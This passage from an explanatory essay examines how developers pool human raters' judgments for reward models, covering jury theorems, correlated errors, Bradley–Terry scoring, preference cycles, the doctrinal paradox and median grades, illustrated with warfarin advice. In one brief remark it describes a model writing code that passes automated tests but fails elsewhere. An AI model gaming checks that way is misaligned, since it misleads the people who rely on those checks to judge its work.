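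For example, let the accuracy gap be 1 in every pair, let both weights be 1, and let the noise be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In 70% of pairs, the more accurate answer has a style handicap of 0.5. The sum without noise is then 0.5, and each rater picks the more accurate answer with a probability of 0.6915. In the other 30%, the handicap is 1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.3085. Over all pairs, a rater is right about 57.7% of the time (0.7 × 0.6915 + 0.3 × 0.3085 = 0.5766).

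If each rater is right 57.7% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives a panel of 101 about a 94% chance of being right. The panel is actually right about 70% of the time, and adding more raters does not improve its accuracy.

| Raters | Condorcet's formula | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 60.9% |
| 11 | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| 101 | 94% | 70% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 70% |

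The panel of 101 is right on nearly all the pairs with the small handicap but wrong on nearly all the pairs with the large one, where a single rater would be right 31% of the time.

A developer would gain much more by reducing the influence of style. If the weight on style fell from 1 to 0.5, a handicap of 1.5 would subtract only 0.75, and the sum would be 0.25 even in the worst pairs. Each rater would then judge about 60% of those pairs correctly, and a panel of 101 would judge about 98% correctly.

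### Errors that raters share without talking

Condorcet's formula fails here because the raters' errors are not independent, even if the raters never meet. If one rater gets a pair right, that pair is more likely to have a small handicap, so the chance that the next rater is right rises from 57.7% to 63.0%. If the first rater gets it wrong, the chance falls to 50.4%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe the same problem among economists. A government asks its advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from communicating. They can still all be wrong together if published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, or if they all rely on the same mistaken theory. Even weather that gives everyone a headache could make their errors coincide. These are common causes, meaning factors that influence more than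 one vote. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, correlated events that don't affect one another have common causes, and they become independent once we hold those causes fixed. For the warfarin answers, the common causes include the neat headings and the sympathetic opening, which every rater sees.

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that holding the common causes fixed makes independence easier to justify but competence harder. If we consider one particular pair, with its facts and style fixed, the raters' choices are plausibly independent, but its style may mislead most people, so we can't assume that raters are competent on it. If we consider a pair drawn at random from a large set, raters may well be right more often than not, but their choices are no longer independent. People who defend both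 premises tend to think of the large set when they argue for competence and of the single pair when they argue for independence.

Dietrich claims only that an observer can rarely tell whether voters are competent on a given problem, not that they usually aren't. Suppose 80 of 101 raters choose the polished answer. Each rater's chance of choosing it is probably about 0.8, so their average competence is about 0.8 if the polished answer is more accurate and about 0.2 if it isn't. To learn the raters' competence, a developer would first have to find out which answer is more accurate.

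The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem that allows for misleading cases. It assumes that votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, and that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example meets the second condition, since competence is 0.69 for 70% of pairs and 0.31 for 30%. Larger panels are more accurate under these assumptions, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the common causes make a vote more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they make the two equally likely. In the example, that limit is 70%.

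Without this condition, a large panel can be less accurate than one rater. Suppose each rater has a 95% chance of being right on 40% of pairs and a 45% chance on the other 60%. A single rater is right 65% of the time, but the majority of a very large panel is right only about 40% of the time, because it is wrong on nearly all the pairs where each rater does slightly worse than a coin toss.

Language models that stand in for human raters have shown a large loss of this kind. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. The majority was actually right 72% of the time, about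 as often as the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

To express this loss as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of *c*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2. In the weighted-sum example, the correlation is only 0.126, but 101 raters are still worth no more than about 7.4 independent votes. The formula also has an upper limit of 1/*c*, so no number of extra raters could bring the total to 8.

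Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers with a known correct choice for each pair. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, below both the 99.5% predicted for independent votes and the best single model's 95.5%.

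People seemed more independent than models in the sentence task. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the "correct" answer for each sentence was the one chosen by the majority of 100 people. Mistakes shared by most people were therefore not counted, so the estimate probably makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

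### One split with two explanations

Suppose 70% of a very large panel chooses answer A over answer B. Perhaps A is more accurate, and each rater has a 70% chance of noticing this. Or perhaps the answers are equally accurate, and 70% of the population likes A's tone while 30% likes B's.

Both explanations predict the same share of votes for A. If the developer draws raters at random and asks each of them once, both also predict the same variation between panels and the same chance that two raters agree (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Votes collected this way therefore can't be used to tell which explanation is true.

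A reward model trained on these labels inherits the problem. Developers usually fit its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the two answers' scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>).

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. For a 70 to 30 split, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the raters are fairly reliable judges of a fact or have divided tastes.

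Under either explanation, the gap of 0.85 describes how one more rater would probably choose, and it is easy to misread. If raters are independent and each is 70% reliable about a fact, a vote of 71 to 30 for A raises the odds that A is correct from even to more than a trillion to one, but the score gap is still about 0.85. If the split reflects taste, the gap shows how many people prefer A but not how strongly.

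Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, a momentary lapse of attention, and the question the rater had in mind. They model all of these in the same way. A population of people with different fixed tastes can produce the same comparisons as one person whose judgment wavers at random.

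They also prove that comparisons cannot in general reveal which option is better on average, even with unlimited data. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, but this aid could determine whether low-income students can afford college. As with the recipe that omitted a nut warning, a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Comparisons do recover the right order in special cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

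The weights in the weighted-sum model may not match what raters really value. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also represent each rater's view of a text as a weighted sum of its features, and they point out that a cognitive bias could change the weights raters use when labelling. If raters behave as if style has a weight of 1, they may care about style that much, or they may care only about accuracy and have been misled by the headings.

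### Borda scores and the most likely order

One can also read people's rankings of three or more options as noisy reports of a true order, as Condorcet did. In the simplest version, one ranking is correct, and each voter has the same chance, better than one half, of comparing any two options correctly. The most likely true ranking is then the one that agrees with the largest number of the voters' comparisons. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) confirms that Condorcet's rule for finding this ranking was statistically correct.

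Reward models use a different rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The best-fitting scores match each answer's predicted win rate against all its rivals to its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher actual win rates get higher scores.

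This can go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
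| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Suppose three people out of five like blue best, and blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. If a colour gets a point each time someone prefers it to another, red has more points than blue because everyone prefers red to green. Without green, blue would have won. A developer could change which of two good answers gets the higher score by adding a third answer that is nobody's favourite.

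Borda counting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 5 points and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive, and labels given for this reason would not be sincere votes about which answer is better.

Whether red is the wrong result depends on what the votes are for. If the aim is to give most people their favourite colour, blue should win. But suppose the five people are judging which of three paints will fade most slowly, a question with a correct answer. The most likely ranking is blue first, then red, then green, because it agrees with 11 of the 15 comparisons. The paint at the top of that ranking may not be the one most likely to be best, because a paint's chance of being best is the total probability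 of all the rankings that put it first. If the six possible rankings were equally likely beforehand, red is most likely to be best when each comparison has less than about a 59% chance of being right, and blue is when the chance is higher.

Red can win here because a unanimous vote is strong evidence even when each judge is only weakly reliable, whereas blue has only two narrow wins. Young points out that, in general, Borda's rule sometimes estimates the best option better than majority rule. So a reward model that scores red highest fails to summarize what the majority wants, but it could still be the better guide to which option is in fact best.

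The Borda result holds exactly only if there are unlimited labels, raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. But in real datasets, as Dai and Fleisig note, each rater sees few of the answers and few raters see each answer, while the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Its score for a new answer about warfarin will therefore depend partly on how raters judged similar text on other subjects.

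### Preference cycles

Sometimes majority preferences don't produce an order. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue. Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is a Condorcet cycle, and all three colours get the same number of Borda points.

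A reward model can't represent a cycle, because if red scores higher than blue and blue scores higher than green, red must also score higher than green. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, reward scores can match every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. It also shows that if at least three raters rank all the answers and their rankings follow a standard random model, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

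That model gives each answer a fixed underlying value, and raters tend to rank higher-valued answers nearer the top, so majorities can form cycles even when everyone's ranking comes from the same values. Three people who rank three options at random form a cycle one time in 18. A cycle among a few raters is therefore weak evidence that there is no correct order.

But if there is a correct order, at least one of the majorities in a cycle must be wrong. If red is better than blue and blue is better than green, green can't be better than red by the same standard. A cycle that persists as the panel grows needs an explanation other than chance. The population might consist of equal groups with the tastes of Ana, Bob and Carla, or raters might be switching standards, for instance by judging one pair on accuracy and another on tone.

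The absence of a cycle doesn't show that there is a fact either. If every rater preferred shorter greetings to longer ones, their choices would form a perfect order, but they could be right or wrong only about length. If the raters in the weighted-sum model all use the same weights, their choices never form lasting cycles, but they still rank the less accurate answer first whenever its style is better by a large enough margin.

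Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend training methods that follow majorities more closely. The model should always choose an option that beats every rival, and in the case of Ana, Bob and Carla it should choose each colour a third of the time. This would represent the group's preferences more faithfully than a Borda score does. But if the colours were competing diagnoses, a model that picked one at random would be wrong at least some of the time.

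### What agreement between raters shows

Developers could distinguish some explanations of a 70 to 30 split by recording who gave each label. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that pooled models ignore that a person's tastes and circumstances carry over from one comparison to the next. Suppose the same raters see two pairs of answers, each with one cheerful opening and one neutral one, and each pair splits 70 to 30 in favour of cheerfulness. If the minority votes are independent errors, 9% of raters should choose the neutral answer both times. If they come from people who always prefer a neutral tone, 30% should.

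However, a lasting false belief about ibuprofen would produce the same pattern as a lasting taste, so tracking raters can show that a disagreement is stable but not whether it is about a fact.

A reward model can also estimate how much hidden context there is without data on who the raters were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness labels alone, but the figure fell to 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could take a sharp fall like this as a sign that raters have answered different questions, though it would not show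 which question anyone answered or whether they answered it correctly.

In 1986, Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method for estimating both the answers to a set of questions and people's competence from agreement alone. It assumes that the questions have one shared set of answers, and that people who don't know an answer guess independently. On yes-or-no questions, two people who know shares *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> of the answers agree with a probability of ½ + ½*d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>.

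Suppose three raters judge hundreds of pairs. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Solving the three equations, which doesn't require an answer key, gives *d* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Raters also guess correctly half the time when they don't know the answer, so they are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

But the same agreement rates would result if the raters were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we have to assume that they do better than chance. The method also recovers the group's shared answers, whether or not they are true. If most raters choose the more polished answer, the model will treat it as correct.

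This is less of a problem when a custom determines which answer is correct. If the question is whether "wheelchair-bound" gives offence in a particular community, and the raters belong to it, their shared answer is good evidence of the custom. The method also checks whether a single pattern of answers explains most of the agreement. A panel with two large camps would usually fail that check, which would warn a developer not to treat either camp's choices as errors.

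For questions of fact, inferring judges' competence from their agreement can fail badly when their errors are correlated. Kohli applied a related method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, to the nine language models. In the main sentence task, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. At best, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the votes were independent.

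The sizes of majorities may also indicate whether voters judge options by shared standards. Feld and Grofman (1990) argue in *Collectivities as Actors* that shared standards should produce predictable patterns in these sizes. They found that votes from 36 elections in unions, professional associations and other non-profit organisations were consistent with those patterns.

The Bradley–Terry formula implies, for example, that if two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, then 80% should prefer A to C. The odds are 2 to 1 in each of the first two comparisons, and multiplying them gives 4 to 1 for the third. In a population divided equally among the tastes of Ana, Bob and Carla, only a third would prefer A to C. A result near 80% would suggest that raters place the answers on a common scale. That scale could still measure charm, or a mixture of charm and accuracy, since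 the formula fits any shared score equally well.

How raters choose after learning more is more informative evidence. If nearly everyone chose the blunt answer about warfarin after reading about the bleeding risk, an earlier 70 to 30 split probably arose because some of them hadn't known about that risk. If 70% still preferred a cheerful greeting after learning everything relevant to the choice, taste would better explain the split.

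Agreement among experts is persuasive for the same reason, but it may come from shared training, as it could for the economists who all trusted the same theory. Agreement is stronger evidence when the experts draw on different sources. For example, a pharmacologist might study how two drugs interact in the body while an epidemiologist counts patients admitted to hospital with bleeding, and both conclude that the combination is dangerous.

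Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that there is no right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even all the evidence in a trial may not settle whether the defendant is guilty, although the defendant either committed the crime or didn't.

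## Asking about truth separately

A developer who wants to know which of two answers about warfarin is more accurate can ask raters only about accuracy. Their votes can then be correct or incorrect, which may not be true of votes on which answer is "better". But raters may still judge something other than accuracy, and the developer eventually has to combine their accuracy judgments with everything else that makes a reply good.

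### Separate questions and matched answers

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed 100 university students pairs of answers to the same question, one by a language model and one by a real user of a discussion platform. The students chose which answer looked more like a real user's, and which one they would prefer to like or endorse. There is a fact about who wrote each answer, whereas the second question asks for a preference. Both questions appeared on the same page, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgments.

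Splitting the question like this would change some raters' choices about warfarin but not others'. In the panel where 40% of raters noticed the false assurance, the polished answer got 10% of the vote from raters who chose it despite the error and 48% from raters who missed it. If the button is labeled "more accurate" and everyone takes it literally, the 10% switch to the blunt answer. The 48% still think the polished answer is accurate, partly because it looks so thorough, so they don't switch. The blunt answer then wins by only 52 to 48.

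The developer could also match the answers in style, for example by rewriting both as plain paragraphs of the same length, so that style doesn't sway the raters who missed the error. If these raters then chose at random, the polished answer's share would fall to 30%. In the weighted-sum model, differences in style limited a large panel's accuracy to about 70%. With matched answers, each rater in that model would be right about 84% of the time on every pair, and a panel of 101 would almost always be right.

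A language model that rewrites the answers to match their style might drop a warning or correct an error by accident. Some features also belong to both style and content. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" sounds more confident than "Ibuprofen may raise the risk", but it also makes a stronger claim, so a rewriter can't give both sentences the same tone without changing what one of them means. Raters who know nothing about warfarin will still make mistakes, although those mistakes should no longer all favour the polished answer.

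A developer can separate the questions further by giving them to different raters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a similar method in which a language model judges each answer, scoring it from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, with a separate prompt and scoring guide for each. The truthfulness prompt doesn't include the helpfulness score, whereas a person who answers two questions on one page remembers the first while answering the second. The model still reads the whole answer each time, including its headings, so a polished style could raise all four scores.

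### Correcting for style after the vote

Public leaderboards such as Arena's can adjust for style by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. The odds of winning then depend on the two models' scores and on how much longer one answer is or how much more bold text it has. The scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

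Zilinskas and colleagues found that, on Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers have that much more bold text. Dividing 1.5 by 1.11 gives odds of about 1.35 to 1, so correcting for bold text lowers the model's expected share of votes to about 57%. Corrections of this size need not change a ranking much, and adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting barely changed how well it matched an index of ability.

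The correction can also remove too much. If careful models put their warnings in bold, some of the apparent effect of bold text is raters' preference for the warnings. It can remove too little as well, because it can't adjust for a confident tone or a sympathetic opening unless someone has measured them. It also works on averages over many votes and leaves individual votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on those votes will still learn from the raters who chose the polished answer about warfarin. Even a perfect correction would only estimate which answers people prefer when style is equal, and they may prefer an answer for its relevance or imagination as well as its accuracy.

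### Known answers and expert raters

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested its 16 raters before they compared long research reports. Each rater judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had agreed on the right choice after long discussion. To join the project, a rater had to match at least 80% of these "gold" labels and pass a follow-up conversation with the lead rater. At least three raters then judged each real pair and wrote down their main reason, and the majority's choice became the label. The researchers flagged any pair that a rater had judged in under three minutes.

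Known answers provide independent information about raters' competence, which a tally of votes can't. But a test of 20 pairs gives only a rough idea of it. If the pass mark is 16 matches, a rater who tosses a coin has a 0.6% chance of passing, one who would match 70% of labels in the long run passes about 24% of the time, and one who would match 80% fails about 37% of the time.

The choice of practice pairs matters more than their number. If the more polished report is also the right choice in 16 of the 20, a rater who judges by polish alone passes the test. To detect such raters, a developer needs many pairs in which the more polished report contains a known error, and should calculate accuracy on those pairs separately.

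A good score is also evidence of different things depending on where the gold labels come from. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of extension, the role in which raters reproduce the designers' judgments. The researchers who compared reports meant their test to give raters a common understanding of four criteria, not to impose a single taste. Raters who pass have shown that they apply the criteria roughly as the researchers do. If the gold labels for questions about drugs came from a pharmacology reference instead, a good score would be evidence that a rater knows something about drugs.

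Such tests also identify experts better than asking people whether they are experts. Expertise can make a great difference on a factual question. Five independent pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time will reach the right majority verdict 99% of the time, compared with 16% for five raters who each have a 30% chance of spotting the error. But people are experts only on particular questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the propositions on which someone is likely to judge correctly their "area of competence". A pharmacist's area of competence includes drug interactions, but may not include whether a frightened patient will find an answer cold.

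### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric replaces an overall judgment with a list of things to look for. A pharmacist might write two items for the warfarin question: the answer says that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding, and it does not say that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe. A rater who knows no pharmacology can check both items, and the polished answer fails the second despite its neat headings.

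Raters who apply this rubric are voting on what the answer contains, because the pharmacist has already decided the medical question, rightly or wrongly. An answer could also satisfy both items in the rubric and still recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol.

Developers can also learn rubrics from comparison labels, which was the purpose of the labels on research reports. A list of criteria is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score. But if raters chose reports for their length, a rubric that predicts their choices may include a criterion, such as "depth of coverage", that in practice rewards length.

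A program can check some answers without a vote, by comparing the model's final answer with a stored one or running the model's code against tests. The reward then tracks correctness directly, provided the stored answer is right and the tests are good, but it tracks only what the program checks. A model can reach the right number by a bad argument, or write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. A program that looked only for "no" in reply to "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" would fully reward an answer that said no and gave a false reason.

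### Coyne's separate pipelines

Coyne mainly recommends rating each quality separately, with its own raters, instructions, checks and method of pooling. He considers even "helpful" too broad, because it includes correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Many of the problems arise before pooling, when developers choose raters and write their instructions, so a better pooling formula would not be enough. The table gives his reasons for assigning raters different roles in different tasks.

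| Task | Example | Role for raters | Coyne's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Is the model right about a medication dose? | Evidence about facts | The matter is objective, and designers know no more about it than raters do |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | The community's standards decide it |
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps mixed with evidence | No fact decides it, and the designers own the product |
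| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | There is a fact about who won, but refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy |

Coyne's reason for the top row needs a qualification. Many raters know no more about doses than the designers do, so the developer would still have to choose people who know about medicines.

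Coyne admits that separate pipelines need more computing power, and that adding more of them would eventually stop being worthwhile. But he points out that some developers already separate a few qualities, as Anthropic did with helpfulness and harmlessness. He also cites a 2024 study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues as evidence that labels for separate aspects work better than overall labels.

### The doctrinal paradox

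A developer who asks raters separate questions has to combine their judgments, and the result can depend on how that is done. Suppose three raters judge an answer that is acceptable only if it is both accurate and relevant.

| | Accurate? | Relevant? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

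The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each rater's own judgments are consistent. Two of the three raters call the answer accurate and two call it relevant, which together make it acceptable, but two of the three reject it. The answer passes if the developer takes the majority view on each criterion and works out the verdict from those results, but fails if the developer takes the majority of the raters' overall verdicts.

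Kornhauser and Sager found this problem in appeal courts in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes three judges in a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The court therefore finds the defendant liable if it votes on each point separately, but not liable if it votes directly on liability.

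A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of pooling judgments on two statements and their combination can meet all of the following conditions.

- It works for every possible set of consistent individual judgments.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgments.
- It counts everyone equally.
- It decides each statement only from people's judgments on that statement, and by the same rule for all statements.

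Pooling by criterion gives up the last condition, because it derives the verdict from "accurate" and "relevant" and doesn't use raters' judgments about "acceptable". Pooling overall verdicts avoids inconsistency by giving no group judgment on the criteria.

It can make sense to ask a group for its verdict but not its reasons. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, imagines a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Its members have aesthetic, religious, economic and scientific reasons, and a majority rejects every proposed statement of why the habitat deserves protection. The evaluators of medication advice were in a similar position, since they preferred the same answers but did not agree on the errors. A developer who only needed to pick a winner could have asked them just for the overall verdict.

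### Which way of pooling finds the truth

When there is a fact about whether an answer is acceptable, the two methods can differ greatly in how often they get it right. List considers people who have a 65% chance of judging each of two criteria correctly. If an answer meets both criteria and a rater's two judgments are independent, the rater has only a 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, chance of recognising this. A rater who is competent on each criterion will therefore probably reject a good answer. By Condorcet's theorem, adding more such raters makes a majority vote on the overall verdict even less likely to accept it. A panel of 101 would accept the good answer about 6% of the time if it voted on the verdict, and about 99.8% of the time if it voted on each criterion separately.

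The problem is worse for long answers, because a rater who asks "Is everything here true?" combines many judgments. If an answer makes ten claims, all of them true, a rater who judges each claim correctly 90% of the time will find no fault in the answer only 35% of the time. To do so more than half the time, the rater would have to judge each claim correctly more than 93% of the time.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two methods when some cases don't meet both criteria. Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague's teaching and research are both good enough for tenure. The same calculation applies when a panel judges whether an answer is both accurate and relevant. The table shows how often the panel's final verdict is right if raters judge each criterion correctly 60% of the time.

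| Kind of answer | 3 raters, by criterion | 3 raters, by verdict | 101 raters, by criterion | 101 raters, by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and relevant | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Only one of the two | 77% | 85% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| All answers, if half are accurate and, independently, half are relevant | 71% | 73% | 98% | 75% |

Pooling by criterion is usually better than pooling verdicts, and far better for the large panel. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that pooling verdicts can do better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, and few cases meet both criteria. The advantage comes from right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. For example, a rater might think an answer is relevant but inaccurate when it is accurate but irrelevant. The rater is wrong on both criteria but still correctly rejects the answer.

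But a score of 73% is less impressive than it looks, because three quarters of the answers in this example are unacceptable. A panel that rejected everything without reading it would be right 75% of the time. List makes this objection to combining both kinds of case into one figure. Similarly, a medical test that always comes back negative is useless, even though it is nearly always right about a rare disease.

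Bovens and Rabinowicz also prove that pooling by criterion is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If most raters are right about both accuracy and relevance, the majority is right about each, but the majority can be right about each even when few raters are right about both. The reasons matter to a developer who trains a separate reward model on the accuracy labels, because rejecting an irrelevant answer as "inaccurate" gives the correct verdict but trains the accuracy model on a false label.

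However, a developer can divide a question too finely. List describes experts who have to say whether a space shuttle is safe to fly. Each is likely to notice that something is wrong but unlikely to identify the faulty part. Suppose an answer makes three claims, one of them false, and each rater has a 60% chance of judging that it contains an error. That 60% consists of a 30% chance of blaming the false claim and a 15% chance of blaming each of the others. A panel of 101 raters voting on whether the answer contains an error will say that it does about 98% of the time. If the panel votes claim by claim, a majority will almost certainly approve all three claims, and the answer will pass. Developers should ask the questions that raters most often get right, and testing raters on questions with known answers can help identify them.

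The choice of method also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When an answer has to meet every criterion, pooling overall verdicts lets through fewer bad answers than pooling judgments on each criterion, but it rejects more good ones. A developer who screens medical advice might accept that tradeoff.

Bovens and Rabinowicz raise two further problems with pooling by criterion. First, the result can depend on which criteria the developer chooses. Suppose an answer counts as well supported if it either cites a source or explains its reasoning. One rater thinks it only cites a source, another thinks it only explains its reasoning, and a third thinks it does neither. Two of the three would call it well supported, but if they vote separately on sources and reasoning, a majority rejects each, and the answer doesn't count as well supported. Second, raters can vote strategically, for instance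 by marking an answer inaccurate because they dislike its tone and want it to lose. But Bovens and Rabinowicz also suggest that separate votes might help when people can't be trusted to use the prescribed criteria, as when professors consider only research in tenure votes.

### Median grades instead of comparisons

Raters could grade each answer for accuracy instead of choosing between two. Morreau (2020), in *Democracy without Enlightenment*, proved a jury theorem for panels that do this. Each member gives an item a grade, such as a number from 1 to 5, and the panel's grade is the median, the middle grade when all are put in order.

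The theorem assumes that one grade is correct, that members grade independently, and that they all have the same chances of grading correctly, too high or too low. It also assumes that their bias is less than their chance of grading correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines bias as the difference between the chances of grading too high and too low. Under these assumptions, the probability that the median grade is correct rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1.

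The middle grade from a large panel can be reliable even if each rater is right less than half the time. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of giving an answer the correct grade, a 45% chance of grading it too high and a 35% chance of grading it too low. The bias is 10 percentage points, less than the 20% chance of a correct grade, so a large panel tends to give fewer than half its grades too high and fewer than half too low. The middle grade is then correct. This happens about 84% of the time with 101 raters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001. In an abstract for ILLC's *Computational Social Choice Seminar* (2018) in Amsterdam, Morreau noted that 6,000 voters, the quorum of the ancient Athenian assembly, can be enough even when each is very unlikely to be right alone.

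Median grades can rank the better of two options higher even when most raters would choose the worse one. Suppose the blunt answer deserves 3 for accuracy, the polished answer deserves 2, and the raters are split equally among the following three ways of grading.

| Raters | Blunt answer | Polished answer | Choice in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 2 | Polished |
| Second third | 3 | 4 | Polished |
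| Final third | 4 | 1 | Blunt |
| Panel | Median 3 | Median 2 | Polished wins by two to one |

Two thirds of these raters would choose the polished answer, so a larger panel would be more certain to pick it. Yet the two medians, both correct, favour the blunt answer. The comparison does not record that some raters see only a small difference and others a large one. Morreau points out that "good" and "bad" put two options in the same order as "fair" and "bad" but convey more information.

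Grades also avoid preference cycles, because a panel can rank any number of answers by their median grades. But the theorem doesn't protect a panel from a cue that affects most of its members. If neat headings lead 60% of raters to grade the polished answer too high, its median grade will be too high in any large panel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that small bias is especially hard to achieve at the ends of the scale. If an answer deserves the lowest grade, raters can only err by grading it too high. The condition then requires them to be right more than half the time, just as Condorcet's theorem does. Median grading therefore has the least advantage for the most dangerous answers, which developers most want to catch.

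### When "more accurate" needs a measure

Asking only about accuracy doesn't guarantee that one answer is more accurate. Suppose a user asks when and where Marie Curie was born. One answer says Warsaw in 1868 and the other says Paris in 1867. She was born in Warsaw in 1867, so each answer gets one point right and one wrong. The first is a year out and the second is more than 1,300 kilometres out, but we have no common scale for comparing the two errors. The user's purpose might determine which is worse, since an error in the year matters more to someone planning an anniversary and an error in the place matters more to someone writing about Polish scientists.

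An answer that was right on both points would be more accurate than either of these by any sensible measure. Goodin and Spiekermann count the best available option as correct, but that doesn't provide a way to measure which of two flawed answers is more accurate.

Raters can measure errors by their number or by the share of claims that are false. Suppose a long answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a short one makes four, one of them false. The short answer has fewer errors, but a smaller share of the long answer's claims are false (10% against 25%). Two raters who use different measures will disagree about which answer is more accurate even if they agree about every claim. Using the share also makes it easier for a long answer to win, so length can again affect the comparison through the definition of accuracy.

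A developer can avoid much of this by asking raters whether each claim is true. Raters can be right or wrong about where Curie was born, and a majority of competent raters will probably be right. The developer can then choose and state a measure for combining the results, instead of leaving each rater to apply an unstated one.

### Facts, values and the final weighting

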